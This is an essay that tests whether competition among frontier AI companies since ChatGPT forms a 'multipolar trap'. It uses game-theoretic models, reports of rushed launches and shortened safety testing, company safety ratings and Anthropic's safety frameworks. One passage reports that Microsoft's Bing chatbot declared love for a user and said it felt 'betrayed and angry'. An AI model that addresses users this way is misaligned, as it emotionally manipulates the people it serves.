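# The multipolar trap as a model of competition between frontier AI companies since ChatGPT

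## What is a multipolar trap, and what would put AI companies in one?

A multipolar trap is a situation in which competitors, each acting in its own interest, reach a result that they all like less than one they could have had by agreement. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander popularised the idea in a 2014 essay, "Meditations on Moloch", which lists examples ranging from arms races to cancer. The essay personifies the forces that produce such traps as Moloch, a god of child sacrifice whom Alexander took from a poem by Allen Ginsberg. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and its rivals hurried to respond, many observers have said that the frontier AI companies, those that train the most capable general AI models, are in a trap of this kind. These observers usually name OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, and say that the companies are sacrificing safety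 to compete.

In Alexander's account, people compete for one thing, and somebody finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else of value. Those who make the trade pull ahead, and the rest must copy them or drop out. Once everyone has made the trade, the competitors are in roughly the same relative positions as before, but without the thing they gave up.

One of the essay's examples comes from Alexander's own *Non-Libertarian FAQ* (reposted in 2017). A thousand fish farms share a lake, and in clean water each would earn $1,000 a month. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out the whole profit. A filter that solves the problem costs $300 a month, so each farm earns $700 if they all run one. Then an owner called Steve unplugs his. He earns $999 while the others earn $699, and they start to unplug theirs. Once 400 farms have stopped filtering, Steve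 earns $600 and those still filtering earn $300. Steve proposes a pact to filter, and everyone signs except Mike. Mike now earns $999, and the others start unplugging again. Alexander's remedy is a "King of the Lake" who forces everyone to filter.

Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, applied this logic to AI before a forum of US senators. The *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (2023) attributes the race to a "tech sector market dynamic" that drives "reckless, runaway scaling" at the expense of safety. Tegmark knew Alexander's essay, which is listed among the works mentioned in the notes to his interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Liv Boeree, a former poker champion, used the name Moloch. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, she called it a "trap of misaligned game theoretic incentives" and gave military spending as an example. Her *TED talk on Moloch and AI*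 applied the idea to AI companies. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology, spoke of a race instead. "The race to deploy becomes the race to recklessness," Harris said in the television interview *AI ‘race to recklessness’ could have dire consequences*, while Raskin talked about how large the danger was.

These people were campaigning for restraint, so their agreement is weak evidence that the diagnosis is right. Testing the diagnosis requires specifying conditions that could turn out to be false.

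### Four conditions

For competition between AI companies to be a multipolar trap with safety as the victim, four things have to be true:

1. Each company prefers a world in which all of them go slower to one in which all of them race.
2. Each company gains by speeding up, whatever the others do.
3. What it gives up for the extra speed is safety.
4. No company can escape alone, and nobody can enforce an agreement.

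The fish farms meet all four conditions, with clean water in place of safety. Any of the four might not hold for AI companies. A company might like the race, or it might pay for speed with its investors' money rather than by cutting its safety work. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices push its rivals to match them, and condition 4 would not hold in such a race.

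### A worked example

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 10. If they move at the same speed, each gets 5. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the other gets 2. Each company that rushes adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster, in which each company would lose L. A lone rusher expects 8 − 0.1L, and its careful rival expects 2 − 0.1L. If both rush, each expects 5 − 0.2L.

| | L = 10 | L = 40 |
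|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 each | 5 each |
| One rushes | 7 for the rusher, 1 for the other | 4 for the rusher, −2 for the other |
| Both rush | 3 each | −3 each |

If L = 10, a company that rushes gets 7 instead of 5 when its rival is careful, and 3 instead of 1 when its rival also rushes. So both companies rush and get 3 each, when they could have had 5 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

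With L = 40, a company no longer gains by rushing. Being careful gives it 5 instead of 4 if its rival is careful, and −2 instead of −3 if its rival rushes. Rushing always moves 3 units of the prize to the company that rushes and adds 0.1L to its losses, so the company gains only when L is below 30. Above 30, two entirely selfish companies would both be careful without a treaty.

Katja Grace, an AI researcher known for surveys of expert forecasts, argued in a 2023 *Time* essay, "AI Is Not an Arms Race", that AI may well lie on that safer side of the line. She compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far shore. Anyone who sprints may break the ice and fall through with everyone else, so even a selfish person may do better to walk. A reader commenting on Madhav's summary, *The case for halting AI development*, quoted a similar remark by Tegmark, "this isn't an arms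 race, it's a suicide race". If Grace and Tegmark are right, condition 2 is false, and why the companies are racing still needs to be explained.

The best reply is that the companies don't share one L. Suppose company A puts it at 10 and company B at 40. A then rushes whatever B does, and B is careful whatever A does. A gets 7 by its own estimate, while B gets −2 by its own and would get −3 if it rushed too. The less worried company therefore sets the risk for both. A also has no reason to sign an agreement, because B is already careful and mutual care would cut A's payoff from 7 to 5. B could threaten to rush unless A slows down, and A would give in if it believed the threat, but carrying it out would leave B worse off by B's own estimate. A payment could work, since B would give up to 7 for A's restraint and A would accept anything above 2.

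A company that thinks highly of its own competence is also more likely to rush. If it believes that its rushing adds only five points of risk, because its engineers are better, it will rush at any L below 60. Grace's sprinter reasons the same way about the neighbour on the ice. Grace is right that reckless speed may not serve the racer, but that alone gives little reason to expect the racer to stop, because the companies that set the pace will tend to be the ones that think the risk is low.

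### What the formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a version of the trap in which companies choose how much safety to give up, instead of simply rushing or not. Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

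If a team doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount δ raises its chance of winning by δ/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. The cut also adds δ to the risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Teams therefore take less care when they have more rivals, because each is less likely to win and bear the risk it has added. They take more care when μ is large, because capability then decides the race and cutting safety does little to improve a team's chances.

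The formulas give these chances of disaster when μ = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams makes the race safer in every case. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, a larger field makes it more likely that the winner is a strong team that had no need to take risks. The race is always safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', a result that surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions. Whether it is safer for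 teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the other conditions. In the rows with low enmity, full knowledge is safer.

All this assumes a single round with a single winner, but real companies release model after model and react to each other. Two economics papers from autumn 2026 deal with speed over time.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each decide what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A company that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a disaster at any company destroys what all three have at stake. If the companies race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff,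 they take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 4 percent. Restraint by one company achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

Those numbers are illustrative, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the pull of the prize so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore isn't evidence that companies are racing, but it gives a measure of how strong that pull must be if they race that fast. At that speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Impatience and each company's disregard for the risk it puts on the others would explain turning down a reduction of only 0.0075, so the contest for the prize has to account for the rest.

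Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more hopeful result in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They wrote it after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In their model, two firms choose their speed at every moment while a safety threshold rises at a constant fraction g of top speed. Danger begins when the more capable firm passes the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β.

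Whether the firms race or pace depends on the effective hazard, a summary measure of the danger of racing. Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and firms that start level can't keep pacing forever. Above (1 − g)α, perpetual racing is not an equilibrium, meaning that a firm could gain by departing from it alone. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. The loss is only 1.5 percent, but it makes slowing down alone a mistake, even though both firms would earn more if both paced.

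Above the lower cutoff, both firms also do better by pacing than by racing. Below it, they race because racing suits them, and condition 1 fails. Above it, firms that can see each other's progress can hold each other to a slow pace, because each knows that if it cheats, the other will start racing, so there is no prisoner's dilemma. Secrecy brings back the dilemma that the payoffs alone created in the worked example. If firms can hide new models for long enough before releasing them, and the hazard isn't very high, a firm that cheats can build a large enough lead before the other notices to make pacing collapse, even though both firms prefer pacing.

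### Other readings of the same race

The middle band in Fudenberg and Koh is an assurance game, in which each company would be careful if it were sure of the others. The worked example becomes one if the second company to rush adds five points of risk instead of ten, since most of the danger is there already. At L = 40, each company's payoff is still 5 if both are careful, and a company that rushes alone gets 4. If its rival rushes, a company now gets −1 by joining in and −2 by holding back, so each company's best move is to copy the other. Companies in that position would make sincere conditional promises, want ways to check on each other, and slow down once they had them. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each company would rush even if it believed the other's promise to be careful.

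AI companies may be in ordinary product competition rather than a multipolar trap. Companies in most fast-moving markets hurry, and nobody calls that a trap. On this reading, AI companies don't want a general slowdown, and they spend on safety what their customers will pay for. Alexander's essay grants that competition often serves human values in this way. A coffee grower can't let the coffee go bad, because the buyers would leave, but might use a pesticide that harms them without their knowing. Ordinary competition should therefore make AI companies attentive to wrong answers and leaked data, and much less attentive to dangers that customers can't see or that fall on other people.

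*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that people aren't perfectly selfish and that assuming 95 percent selfishness instead of 100 changes the outcome. In the worked example, whether the outcome changes depends on whom the other 5 percent is for. A company that gives its rival's payoff a weight of 5 percent still rushes at any L below about 27. Now suppose the disaster would also cost the rest of the world 1,000, and the company gives that loss a weight of 5 percent. At L = 10, rushing gains the company 2 and imposes an expected loss of 100 on outsiders. Five percent of that loss is 5, which is more than the gain, so the company stays careful. Fudenberg and Koh likewise note that pacing gets easier if firms count any of society's losses as their own. The objection holds if the people in charge believe that rushing adds ten percentage points of risk.

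A less charitable reading is that the companies want to race. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sounded pleased in early 2023 to have made Google dance, and Tegmark pointed out to the senators that building superintelligence is the leading companies' stated goal. Suppose speed itself is worth 3 to a company, because it brings glory or because the company believes the technology will be in better hands. With L = 10, mutual rushing is then worth 6 to each and mutual care still 5, so neither would want an agreement to be careful. Such companies would keep their pace even with a safe lead, and would turn down enforceable limits. Alexander's essay offers one such motive. It ends in the hope that one superintelligence with humane values could permanently end destructive competition, which is a reason to build it before anyone else builds one.

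The race may also be partly caused by talk of a race. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Stephen Cave warned in "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage" (2018) that such talk is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes caution look like losing and can start a real race. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that claims of a sprint between the United States and China towards superintelligence went beyond the evidence about China. Both papers are mainly about states, but companies make similar claims. Tegmark quotes a 2023 post in which OpenAI called superintelligence "inherently part of the technological path we are on". Anyone who accepts that will see little point in holding back. If such talk drives the race, we should find companies overestimating their rivals, and good evidence that a rival is slower than they feared should calm them.

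But AI companies hardly need rhetoric to know that they have competitors, since they can read each other's launch announcements and price lists. Accurate information can also make a race more dangerous. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent when two bitter rivals learn each other's real strength. Rhetoric matters more in an assurance game, where each company's choice depends on what it expects the others to do, so both racing and pacing can sustain themselves. It matters most when it concerns things rivals can't check, such as the models a company has built but not yet released.

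## What happened to safety when companies raced after ChatGPT?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had pioneered much of the underlying research but had no rival product on the market, partly by choice. It had announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but then judged it too risky to release, according to *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 New York Times report carried by Communications Today. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, told the executives who review its advanced technology to fast-track AI projects. According to a presentation that reached the New York Times, Google would "recalibrate" the level of risk it was willing to take.

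Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and that OpenAI would "continually decrease" the risk it accepted as its models grew more powerful. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported in January that Meta employees were sharing memos urging the company to approve AI products faster.

### "We made them dance"

Microsoft had been worried about Google for years. In 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was "very, very worried" about rivals' progress in AI, and the exchange led to Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI (Confino, 2024). On 7 February 2023 Microsoft announced a new version of its search engine, Bing, built on an OpenAI model more advanced than ChatGPT's.

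Nadella gave The Verge an interview that day, published as Patel's *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search*. Asked whether the new competition would damage relations with Google, he praised the company, called it the "800-pound gorilla" of search and said he hoped it would show that it could dance. His next remark, "I want people to know that we made them dance," was widely quoted.

The rest of the interview shows why Nadella was so cheerful about deliberately provoking Google into a race it would rather have avoided. Google had about 93 percent of the search market and Bing slightly over 3, according to Bove's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete* (2023). Every user Bing won would add to Microsoft's profits, while Google had to defend its existing profits.

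The remark doesn't show that either company knowingly traded safety for speed. In the same interview, Nadella talked about filters for harmful content, care over training data and the AI principles Microsoft had followed since 2016, though he may have been complacent.

Google had unveiled its own chatbot, Bard, that week. In a promotional video, Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value on 8 February, and that its shares fell as much as 9 percent during the day. A lacklustre company event added to investors' fears that Google was losing ground to Microsoft.

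Bing soon had problems too. In long conversations, the chatbot produced messages declaring its love for a user (Fortune, 2023) and saying it felt "betrayed and angry" when a user turned out to be a journalist (Prakash, 2023). Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 messages a day, and stopped the chatbot from discussing itself. Microsoft had had some warning, since people who tried an early version in India had posted similar complaints by November 2022, according to Popular Science's *Microsoft changes Bing chatbot restrictions after much AI-generated weirdness*.

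Despite all this, Bing gained very little. Testifying in the US government's antitrust case against Google in October 2023, Nadella attributed his earlier optimism to "exuberance" over perhaps turning a 3 percent share into 3.5. The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023) points out that he had a motive for sounding gloomy, since a confident Microsoft would have helped Google's defence. But Oreskovic (2023), in *Satya Nadella wanted to make Google dance*, also found that the partnership had produced few gains in market share. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, answered the taunt in May 2024, in an interview quoted by The American Bazaar (2024). He said that one way to go wrong is "playing to someone else's dance music", which is hard to reconcile with Google's code red.

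### What Google and Microsoft gave up

Condition 3 is that companies give up safety for speed. Some of the best evidence for it comes from inside Google. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report that appeared in Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. Google scored its products on several measures of readiness for release. In December 2022, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told her staff that a launch might need a score of only 80 or 85 percent, instead of 99, on "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, but would still need 100 percent on child safety.

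In March 2023 two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release. One employee who tested the chatbot had found that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Two people told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. Gennai disputes this account, saying that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, that she had added risks to their document, and that senior leaders made the decision together. Her dispute with the reviewers doesn't concern the lower standard for fairness, which she suggested herself.

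Microsoft technology executive Sam Schillace argued for speed in an internal email quoted by Communications Today. He wrote that it was an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about "things that can be fixed later", because the first company with a product wins in the long run, sometimes by a margin of only weeks. This is the reasoning of the fish farmer who unplugs his filter. It turned out to be wrong in search, where Microsoft launched six weeks before Google but remained a distant second.

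Microsoft also laid off the last members of its Ethics and Society team in March 2023, although its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. The timing weakens the evidence that competition after ChatGPT caused the layoffs. Microsoft had begun breaking up the team in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and Nadella had decided the previous summer to add AI to all of the company's products, so if a race caused those decisions, it was the older one with Google.

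The faults both companies let through were mostly bias, false statements and strange behaviour. Users and investors could see these faults and reacted within days, but they couldn't have seen that a company had skipped testing its model's knowledge of biological weapons.

### Shorter tests and later documents

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, launched on 13 May 2024. The model was the first big chance to use the company's new procedure for testing for catastrophic risks. Staff squeezed the tests into a single week to meet a date its leaders had set, three people told the Washington Post for a July 2024 report republished by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began.

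A member of the testing team gave the paper a milder account, saying that a week had been enough to finish the tests, that the team had rehearsed beforehand, and that executives had agreed to release an earlier, already tested version if anything alarming came up. The same person admitted that the schedule was "squeezed" and said the team had resolved not to repeat it. The company promised more time in future.

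Nine months later the Financial Times reported the opposite. Eight OpenAI staff and outside testers said they now had days for work that used to take months, according to Jikguard's summary of the story, *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, but some had less than a week with o3, a far more capable model. The Decoder notes in *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* that OpenAI had promised to test specially trained versions of its models for dangerous uses such as designing biological weapons, but had done so only with older, weaker models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, separately said it had tested o3 "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*.

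OpenAI replied that automation had made testing faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Less testing time doesn't necessarily mean less careful testing, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. But some of the GPT-4 testers found dangerous capabilities only after two months of work. Automated tests are good at checking for dangers that somebody has already thought of. If the GPT-4 testers spent those two months working out what to look for, a week of faster tests wouldn't replace that work.

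Companies also began to publish safety documents late. OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), its report on the model's risks and safeguards, on 8 August, nearly three months after the launch. It shows that outside testers kept looking for faults until late June. OpenAI had held back some audio and video features for further safety work, which may be a harmless reason for part of the delay. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the company released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety document about three weeks later. A late report prevents outsiders from judging the tests while the launch is still news, though it doesn't prove that the tests were poor.

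Some of the people closest to safety work have left in protest. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left that February, said safety work was rushed to meet shipping dates. In autumn 2026, David Robinson left OpenAI, weeks after Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic over similar fears. Robinson had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

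Resigning is a sacrifice, and these people knew more than any outsider. But they are not a representative group, since employees who think the tests are adequate have no reason to announce it. Leike later joined Anthropic, a competitor.

### Meta's open models

In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had leaked the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That July Meta let almost anyone download Llama 2 for free and build products with it. A company can't recall weights once they are public, and users can train the safeguards out of them.

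Meta gave up control of its models when it released their weights, but it wasn't copying a rival, since OpenAI and Google kept their best weights private. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving them away cost it little. Open models still put pressure on other companies. The Financial Times' sources blamed OpenAI's shorter safety tests partly on competition from open-weight models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

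Meta has since become more guarded. Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that by mid-2026 the company had published a fuller safety framework, with provisions on losing control of AI, and was paying outsiders to find flaws that could lead to catastrophe. It also criticises Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for weakening an earlier pledge to pause. Keeping weights private protects a company's investment as well as the public, so the change is only modest evidence of growing caution.

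### The ratings

The same index contains the broadest comparison of company practice. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered. An A+ is worth 4.3 points and an F is worth 0.

| | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score | Plans for existential risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
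| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

Of the eight companies graded in both editions, four received lower grades the second time and only Meta received a higher one. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for restraint, although its reviewers set the grades. It also added indicators on military use and safety incidents between the two editions, so the lower grades may partly reflect a harder assessment. A newer rating, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), doesn't help settle this, because it measures how well models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, not how companies behave.

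The spread of scores is more informative than the trend. All nine companies face the same rivals, yet Anthropic scores eight times as high as Mistral, which suggests that competition leaves companies considerable choice. The three companies with the best grades are also among the strongest commercially, whereas on Alexander's lake the careless pull ahead. These three may be able to afford more safety staff, in which case the pressure falls hardest on companies trying to catch up. That would fit the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team that knows it is weak takes more risks.

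Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some of them made the promise depend on what competitors do, which ties the lower standards directly to competition.

### Times when companies held back

OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, and held it back throughout the period when Google was most alarmed. This is the clearest early case of a leader taking its time. But its partner Microsoft had already put an early version of GPT-4 in front of users, through the new Bing, five weeks before OpenAI's release.

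Anthropic went further in April 2026 and kept its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and had found thousands of them across nearly every major operating system and browser. A working attack could cost less than $50. Anthropic gave access to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first.

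Here Anthropic gave up sales for the sake of safety, the opposite of what condition 3 predicts. But the restriction applied to selling the model, not to building its successors, and in June Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with added safeguards. Anthropic may also have had time to spare. The research group Epoch AI judged in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The same decision would have been harder for a company with rivals close behind.

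Rivals have sometimes worked together too. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published what they found, including faults in their own products. The models were already on the market, so the tests delayed no launch, but they let each company's models be checked by a competitor with strong reason to look for problems.

Safety work has also grown in absolute terms. OpenAI hired more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4, and more than 100, who together spoke 45 languages, to probe GPT-4o. In June 2026 it gave METR (2026) a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual guardrails, and access to the model's raw reasoning. This growth rules out the cruder claim that the race has emptied companies' safety teams, but it doesn't refute condition 3, which concerns what companies would have done with more time. Safety work can also grow and still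 fall behind if the danger grows faster.

### Did competition cause it?

Every company building frontier AI has rivals, so none can show how such a company would act without them. The closest available comparison is Google before and after ChatGPT. Google had held back Meena, but it released Bard less than four months after ChatGPT launched, over its own reviewers' objections. Its executives cited the need to move faster, which makes this the strongest case for competition as the cause. But ChatGPT's popularity also showed that millions of people would happily use a chatbot that made things up, which reduced the likely damage to Google's reputation. A monopolist that learned this might have released Bard too, though probably more slowly.

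OpenAI's motives are harder to separate. It launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference, which looks like rivalry. But it also had investors to satisfy and revenue to earn, and software companies without serious competitors also set launch dates and lose sleep over them. Some cuts had more ordinary causes. Google's responsible AI team lost at least three people in January 2023, as part of layoffs that affected about 12,000 workers across the company.

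The evidence also depends on who talks. Each newspaper report relies on three to 18 people, mostly anonymous and mostly unhappy, while the companies reply through spokespeople. Outside evaluators aren't fully free to talk either. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published findings. The companies probably look worse than they are in leaks and better in official reports, but nobody can say by how much.

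Simulation games avoid some of these problems because the organisers control the conditions of the race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players act as AI companies and governments. Races repeatedly destabilised the games, and players often reached agreements but struggled to keep them robust. However, these findings are the organisers' impressions, and the players faced no real financial pressure or risk of disaster. To measure how competition affects safety, the organisers would also need to run games in which a company has no rivals, and count the precautions players take.

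## Can one careful company pull the others up?

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic early the next year. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, they reasoned that powerful AI was coming whether or not careful companies built it, so careful companies should be at the frontier, where they could make safety something companies compete on. Jack Clark, a co-founder, put the argument in more commercial terms in Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for *Time*: "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money."

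This would break condition 4 only if one company can change the others' incentives. Otherwise, Anthropic is just another competitor.

### How the pull is supposed to work

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes three ways one careful company could lead others to be more careful. Anthropic publishes safety techniques, which other companies can adopt. Its responsible practices attract talented people, so rivals copy the practices. And it publishes detailed analyses of risk, which help the public oversee the industry. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, for instance, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe hidden faults in their goals, and listed reasons it might be wrong.

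Amodei gives an example from recruiting. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. In the two-company example with L = 10, a company gains 2 by rushing, so the dilemma disappears if it also loses more than 2 because staff leave for its careful rival.

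Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and he obviously benefits if people believe the story. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite whatever practice they think Anthropic values, which would mislead the other company about what recruits want.

Even if the mechanism is as strong as Amodei believes, it should work better for some precautions than for others. Anthropic funded research into the inner workings of AI models for years before it had any commercial value, and published the results. A rival can copy that by hiring a team. A rival would give up much more by copying a slowdown, and it might lose some talented recruits who prefer to work on the most advanced models.

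Amodei also concedes "a real tension", because a company at the front can do more to raise the others' standards, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

### Holding back Claude

Anthropic finished training its first chatbot, Claude, in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. Amodei knew that a release could bring fame and fortune, but he kept Claude in-house for more safety testing, partly because he didn't want to start a race. About three months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Perrigo thinks the delay probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut".

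Anthropic's decision to hold back could hardly have prevented a race. One company's restraint can delay a race only until another company is ready to start one, and OpenAI was ready within months. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei put the delay at roughly six months, so the race was already under way for about half of it.

The decision did improve Anthropic's reputation, because many people in AI safety took it as a sign that the company would put safety ahead of money. Amodei's recruiting depends on that belief. He compared the choice to a prisoner's dilemma in which the market rewards companies that take risks, and said he wanted to change the incentives to remove the dilemma.

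### The spread of safety frameworks

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first safety framework of its kind. Anthropic promised that if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, a matching set of safeguards would be in place. It called these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after the biosafety levels for handling germs. ASL-3 is meant for models that could let an unskilled person do biological weapons work that would otherwise take something like a PhD in virology. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, including programs called classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

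OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that 11 companies besides Anthropic had one by early 2026. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. Anthropic (2026) counts all this among the RSP's successes.

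Dubach points out that companies under the same political pressure might have written similar frameworks without Anthropic's example. The dates support him. Britain held the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, a month before OpenAI's framework appeared. Google DeepMind published its framework days before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised to produce frameworks by the next summit, in Paris. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit.

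Political pressure explains the timing of the companies' frameworks better than their content. The Seoul promise called for risk thresholds with safeguards attached, a design that Anthropic had published eight months earlier, and Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP. Most likely, companies used Anthropic's template to meet a deadline set by governments. Anthropic would still have influenced them, but with much more help from governments than in Amodei's account of candidates and customers.

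Some companies have also installed classifiers similar to Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons. This is better evidence of a race to the top than a published framework, since classifiers cost money to run and sometimes block innocent customers. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) calls the company's strategy "deeply flawed" but accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

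Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a think tank, told Perrigo in 2024 that a voluntary process like the frameworks "could easily fall by the wayside to the profit motive", and that governments needed to step in so that companies weren't setting their own thresholds.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic used to describe the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause.

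The policy always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help stop it. The October 2024 version went much further, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would also make the case for regulation to the US government.

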